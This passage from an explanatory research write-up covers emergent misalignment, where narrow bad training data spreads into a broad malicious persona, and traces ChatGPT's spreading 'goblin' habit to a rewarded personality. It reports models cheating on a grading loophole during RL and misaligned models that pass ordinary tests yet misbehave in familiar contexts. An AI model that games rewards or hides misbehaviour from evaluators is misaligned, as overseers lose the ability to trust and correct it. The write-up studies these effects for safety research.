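Here p_in is the rate in the training domain and p_out is the rate in the other domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If α is −1 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other domain 34% of the time. If the medical rate were 98%, the rate in the other domain would be 58%.

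Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties against overfitting mostly moved models along this line. Settings that reduced the spread usually did so by teaching the trait less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell, whatever the learning schedule. The line is less reliable for a model that was not used to fit it, explaining a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

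Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. If a larger or more varied set of bad examples teaches the trait better, their result implies the trait will also spread further. Repeating the same examples may add less. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the probability of misaligned choices levelled off after the first pass through the insecure code. These results don't separate the effect of the examples' variety from the effect of their number. Slocum and colleagues did separate the two for implanted beliefs, and found that more varied documents strengthened a belief's indirect consequences. Nothing in that result depends on the belief being true or the trait being good, so variety can probably strengthen the spread of a bad trait too.

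### Old bird names

The effects of harmless data can also spread in this way. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published experiments on what they called weird generalization. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

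Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked the models ten general questions, such as how many states the US has and which inventions will change everyday life, and used an LLM judge to decide whether each answer sounded like it came from the nineteenth century. After the models were trained on 600 examples with old names, at most 10% of their answers did.

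In these examples, every request came from a user called Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with those of Audubon's names that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma but stayed low for users with other names. Adding ordinary data of the same kind can therefore tie an unusual persona to a cue, such as a user's name, instead of diluting the persona.

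Those rates are probably too high. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century in related Gemma runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained just a few archaic fragments. A stricter reader checked 40 of these answers and accepted 27.5%.

### Inferring an author from the data

Both experiments fit the idea that a model learns what kind of author would write its training data and then writes as that author. The supplement to the insecure-code study calls this the best current explanation. It proposes that the model infers a malicious intention behind the data and carries it into other contexts. It adds that this inference would be surprising in a weak model, which would explain why the effect is larger in more capable ones.

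This is the selection hypothesis applied to a very lopsided dataset. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. If the helpful character would supply flawed code without a warning 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, one such example raises the malicious character's probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the example wouldn't change the probabilities.

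The account has to explain why the model doesn't adopt the persona of a merely incompetent programmer, who would also write insecure code. One possible reason is that the code is consistently insecure, whereas a careless person would get some of the 6,000 tasks right. Similarly, a modern historian might use the bird names, but pretraining text probably contains far more nineteenth-century authors who use them without comment.

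Models can also describe such a trait. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained GPT-4o to pick the riskier option in multiple-choice questions that never used words such as "risk". When asked for one word to describe its attitude to risk, this model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A model trained on the safer options always answered "cautious". The models had learned something more general than which option to choose, although describing a trait doesn't prove that the model inferred an author.

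### Features for a toxic persona

OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activity into 2.1 million features. The search went as follows:

1. They trained GPT-4o on bad code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.
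2. They compared each feature's average activity before and after training on 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They amplified each of these features in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model became misaligned, and suppressed them in the trained models to see whether they recovered.
4. They read the texts that activated the strongest features most.

The feature with the largest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the trained models. Its activity also separated all of the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

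Wang and colleagues' explanation is close to the selection hypothesis. Strengthening a bad persona from pretraining makes the incorrect answers in the training data more likely, so training strengthens that persona along with its other habits. RL that rewarded incorrect answers had the same broad effect. Some reasoning models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona or characters from well-known jailbreaks in their chains of thought. A reward carries much less information than a written response, so Wang and colleagues think the character was already in the model and easy to elicit.

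#### Tests on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B, without that training, raised the rate to 62%. However, only a fifth of the features selected as likely causes produced any misalignment, and the features that training had changed most were not the most effective at producing it. A change in a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature caused the behaviour.

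They then searched a million web documents and found that those activating the effective features most were stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. This fits the selection hypothesis, since a story about a villain provides little evidence about the Assistant's character, while a villainous answer to a user is direct evidence. But the synthetic examples also differed from the documents in wording, so Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the question-and-answer format or the generated phrasing mattered more.

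### Competing explanations

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful training both makes a model adopt a bad character by default and damages its ability to keep characters apart, so instructions to play a particular person affect its answers less. If the training only changed the default character, the model should still be able to play a kind nurse on request, but if it also damaged the ability to keep characters apart, all the characters the model plays should be less distinct.

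Misalignment may also depend on properties of the data that have little to do with intent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts of existing datasets in other formats, such as requests for advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format alone could considerably change the amount of misalignment. Author inference could still explain this, because bad advice looks more malicious when it is given to a person who asks for help. Another possible explanation is that the advice format more closely resembles the test questions.

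Training may also produce the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post summarising other researchers' work, reports that a generally misaligned model fitted the harmful data better than a narrowly misaligned one and was more stable when its parameters changed slightly. This would explain why the behaviour spreads even if the model infers nothing about who wrote the data. It is also compatible with the persona account, since adopting an existing character could be the easier solution.

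The effect of harmful examples depends on which ones are in the training data, not only on how many there are. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of them could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which were removed. Some harmful examples may suggest a less harmful character than the rest do, although the experiment did not rely on that assumption.

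Some characters spread more strongly than others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned an evil, a flattering or a fabricating character from examples in one domain and showed it in others, such as health and careers. The evil character came through more weakly than the other two. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that flattery appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain. A trained character may therefore have spread even if the model shows no obvious malice.

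### What limits the effect

#### Ordinary and corrective examples

Mixing in good examples helps, but the amount needed depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 75% bad data for insecure code and at 25% for subtly incorrect health advice. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero, so a dataset can begin to change a model's character before ordinary tests detect it.

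A little corrective training can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also continued to write more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated data seems to repair the model's broad character better than it repairs the original habit.

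Contrasting examples can also keep a trait from spreading to other characters. The risk-seeking models in *Tell Me About Yourself* tended to describe other people, such as a user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking too. Betley and colleagues added risk questions about six other people to the training data, answered as an ordinary GPT-4o would. This almost stopped the spread, even to people who were not in the added data, and barely weakened the trait in the assistant.

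#### A stated reason for the behaviour

The request for insecure code for a class worked because it gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to data that a developer can't easily correct. During training, the developer uses a system prompt to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the prompt. The behaviour is weaker evidence of the assistant's character because the assistant was following an instruction.

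This protection is incomplete. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the one used in training. The same happened after mixing in harmless data and after corrective training. A model can therefore pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its old training data.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that the effects of training under a system prompt spread less to other contexts when the prompt evokes a character very different from the model's default. Its experiments used persona vectors to measure the distance between the two characters. When earlier training brought them closer together, the effects of later training under that prompt spread more widely.

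#### Training only some layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found one training choice that did change the relationship between learning and spread. They updated only three neighbouring layers of a model at a time. When they trained the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less than when they trained the whole model. In the larger Qwen model, the slope β fell by a median of 0.28. In the earlier illustration, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.3 while keeping α at −1 would reduce unsafe advice in the other domain from 58% to 34% for a model that gave it 98% of the time in the training domain.

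The choice of layers made little difference for flattery. Choosing layers to limit spread would also not suit a developer who wants good traits to spread. Training the early layers might work better for that purpose, since it sometimes spread unsafe behaviour further than training the whole model did, but the experiments did not test good traits.

### What atypical examples imply about their author

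These results suggest that the oddness of an example matters less than what it implies about the character who wrote it. The same insecure code had very different effects depending on why the assistant wrote it. Wang and colleagues also compared obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with subtly wrong advice that contained plausible technical detail. The subtle advice was less strange but produced slightly more misalignment. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

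Vetter and colleagues cite research in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences also caused emergent misalignment. This result is harder to explain, because unpopular taste in music does not imply a wish to hurt anyone. A model might infer that the data's author is a contrarian who rejects whatever most people value, including their safety. The oddness of the data might also have an effect of its own, and nobody can rule that out while the inferred author is only a guess made after seeing the result.

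A developer who writes deliberately atypical data can still ask who would plausibly have written all of it. If the data shows an assistant that doesn't mind being turned off and only ever replies "That's fine", the author could be secure and cooperative, or could care about nothing. Examples in which the same assistant works carefully and hands over its notes before a shutdown would fit the secure, cooperative author much better. After training, the developer can ask the model to describe its attitude to being turned off in one word, as Betley and colleagues did with risk, and see whether it answers "calm" or "indifferent".

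## ChatGPT's goblins: a rewarded style that spread

Like narrow SFT data, a reward in RL can give a model a habit that appears outside the contexts where the model learned it. From late 2025, users noticed ChatGPT using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, whatever the subject. One user complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* about the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality the company had deliberately made unusual.

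ChatGPT lets users choose among several personalities, and until March 2026 one of them was called Nerdy. Its system prompt described a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language and enjoys the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models with RL, using a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style.

### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

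The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate across the other personalities.

Personalities other than Nerdy were affected too. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit may have spread most easily to styles that resemble Nerdy, or it may have spread evenly but shown up mainly where the prompt invites jokes and metaphors.

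OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher. This explained why goblins appeared under the Nerdy prompt but not why they appeared elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the prompt was present. So OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

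The same relative increase can produce very different absolute increases. If mentions rose from 2% to 8% of responses under the Nerdy prompt, the same fourfold rise elsewhere might be from 0.02% to 0.08%, which few users would notice.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses are excluded. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

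### From a reward to the next model's training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which works as follows:

1. A reward gives playful responses higher scores.
2. Some of those responses contain a particular verbal habit, such as calling a problem a little goblin. The scoring need not depend on the word itself. If playful responses contain the word more often than others do, rewarding playfulness makes the word more common.
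3. The model uses the word more often, and not only under the Nerdy prompt, because the same parameters produce every personality.
4. Developers use some of the model's outputs as SFT data. If a stored example leaves out the Nerdy prompt, the goblin looks like part of the assistant's ordinary manner.
5. The trained model uses the word more readily, so the next set of outputs contains more of it.

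RL usually scores each response separately, so a model is not penalized for making the same joke in thousands of conversations. The Nerdy prompt allowed many kinds of playfulness, but one reliable kind can be enough to earn a good score. OpenAI says one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. As with Gemini's clarifying questions, the problem was visible only across many responses.

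An invented example shows how quickly such a loop could work. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains "goblin", that a response with the word is w times as likely as any other to enter the next training set, and that the next model uses the word exactly as often as its training set does. If p is the share of responses with the word before a round, the share after it is

p′ = wp / (1 − p + wp)

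With w = 3, the word's share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.6%, 7.5% and 20% over five rounds. If reused outputs make up only half of each training set, and the word stays at 0.1% in the other half, its share reaches only 1.4% after five rounds. If w is also lowered to 1.5, the share levels off at about 0.2%. Text from outside the loop can therefore stop the word from spreading when the preference for it is weak, but only slows the spread when the preference is strong.

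In recursive training without a reward, words survive by chance, whereas here the reward favors the same words in every round. OpenAI has not published the strength of the preference, the number of rounds or the share of reused outputs, so outsiders cannot tell which version of the example is closest to what happened.

### How strong the evidence is

The account contains no absolute rates. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which could be a change from one response in 10,000 to one in 3,600, or from one in 50 to one in 18. The user who complained about GPT-5.4 estimated that the word came up in over half of their conversations, but people who often see an odd word are the most likely to write about it.

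OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and does not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that high would occur about 1% of the time, so the finding is probably not due to chance. OpenAI also does not say how much higher the scores were, or who or what assigned them. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not.

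The main evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is that the two trends are parallel. Such a spread would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that a trait's rate in the training domain predicted its rate in others. But a separate cause, such as another reward for lively writing, could also have produced both trends. The released models don't show the same parallel, since mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and only 1.6-fold under the default personality. Those models differ by more than a single round of RL, which may explain the gap, but OpenAI does not discuss it. OpenAI's account also doesn't report the direct test, which would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the Nerdy reward is present.

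*The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a more controlled, small-scale test that used SFT instead of RL. A model answered ordinary prompts from Tülu 3's data and included a goblin in every response. Small open models were then trained on these answers, sometimes in two stages. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins after each kind of training.

| Goblin training | With the persona prompt used in training | With other prompts |
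|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In a fresh model, the habit stayed almost entirely with the persona it was trained under. When the researchers used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the persona prompt, goblins were still 62 percentage points more common with it than with other prompts. But in a model that already had the habit, the same kind of training under a persona prompt raised the rate of goblins under other prompts by about 22 percentage points.

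This makes OpenAI's loop more plausible. Once some goblins had entered the model's default style through reused outputs, further Nerdy training could have strengthened them everywhere. It also suggests that the initial spread beyond the Nerdy persona needs an explanation, because training under one persona did not cause much spread by itself. Results may differ with RL or in a model as large as GPT-5.4.

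Outsiders have confirmed that the habit existed, but not what caused it. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the model comparison site Arena plotted creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them, and reported the same rise. The post also describes direct tests of the models, which gave weaker evidence. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in eight of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins in ten attempts when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

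The author took this as evidence that the training rewards were not the cause, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. But ten attempts without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The questions also asked about words and creatures, whereas users had seen goblins in metaphors about insurance and ovens. Developers testing for a verbal habit need to sample the kind of conversation where it occurs.

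### What each remedy could reach

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March had the quickest effect. If its users then received responses like everyone else's, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about two-thirds. But withdrawing a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so retiring the personality could not remove the mentions under other personalities.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words, so that reward will not reinforce the habit in later models. Removing it does not undo what a model has already learned, and a new model can still pick up the habit from training on old outputs.

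To break that link, OpenAI filtered out training data containing creature words. A word list with only goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, and one with every animal would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. The filter also misses text that has the overfamiliar tone users first complained about but names no creature. Even a complete list might not be enough, since filtering did little to reduce Gemini's validating openings. OpenAI gives no results from a model trained after these two changes, and both came too late for GPT-5.5.

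For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It appears twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. It works only where the prompt is present, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

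Instructions may also override a habit only partly. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a small model that had learned to accept every harmful request still accepted 26% of them when prompted to refuse, while the original model accepted none. PC Gamer calls the goblin instruction a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI addressed the suspected causes for later models.

### Separate personalities with shared habits

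A menu of personalities offers variety while giving each user one consistent character. The instructions in a personality's prompt affect only the people who choose it, and they disappear when the user switches. But anything the model learns while training under that prompt may also affect the other personalities, because they all share the same parameters. Training one personality to be more distinctive can then make the others more alike, if they all pick up its characteristic words.

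A developer could train a separate model, or a small set of added parameters, for each personality. Rewarding a style in one personality would then leave the others unchanged, but would require more training and maintenance. The style could still spread if the developer later pooled the outputs of all the personalities as SFT data for the next model.

Another option is to keep one model and preserve its default behaviour during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* taught Qwen3-4B the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model then mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with other prompts. Mixing in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt kept the habit under the training prompt (63%) but nearly removed it under others (4%).

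Their version for RL adds a penalty when the model's behaviour without the training prompt moves away from the original. They tested it on programming problems with a loophole in the grading, where ordinary RL led the model to cheat in about half of its responses. With the penalty, the model almost never cheated under any prompt, including the one used in training, and it kept most of its gain in accuracy. This is a good result for cheating, which is unwanted under every prompt. But if the penalty worked the same way on a style, it might also have kept the Nerdy personality from learning the style it was meant to have.
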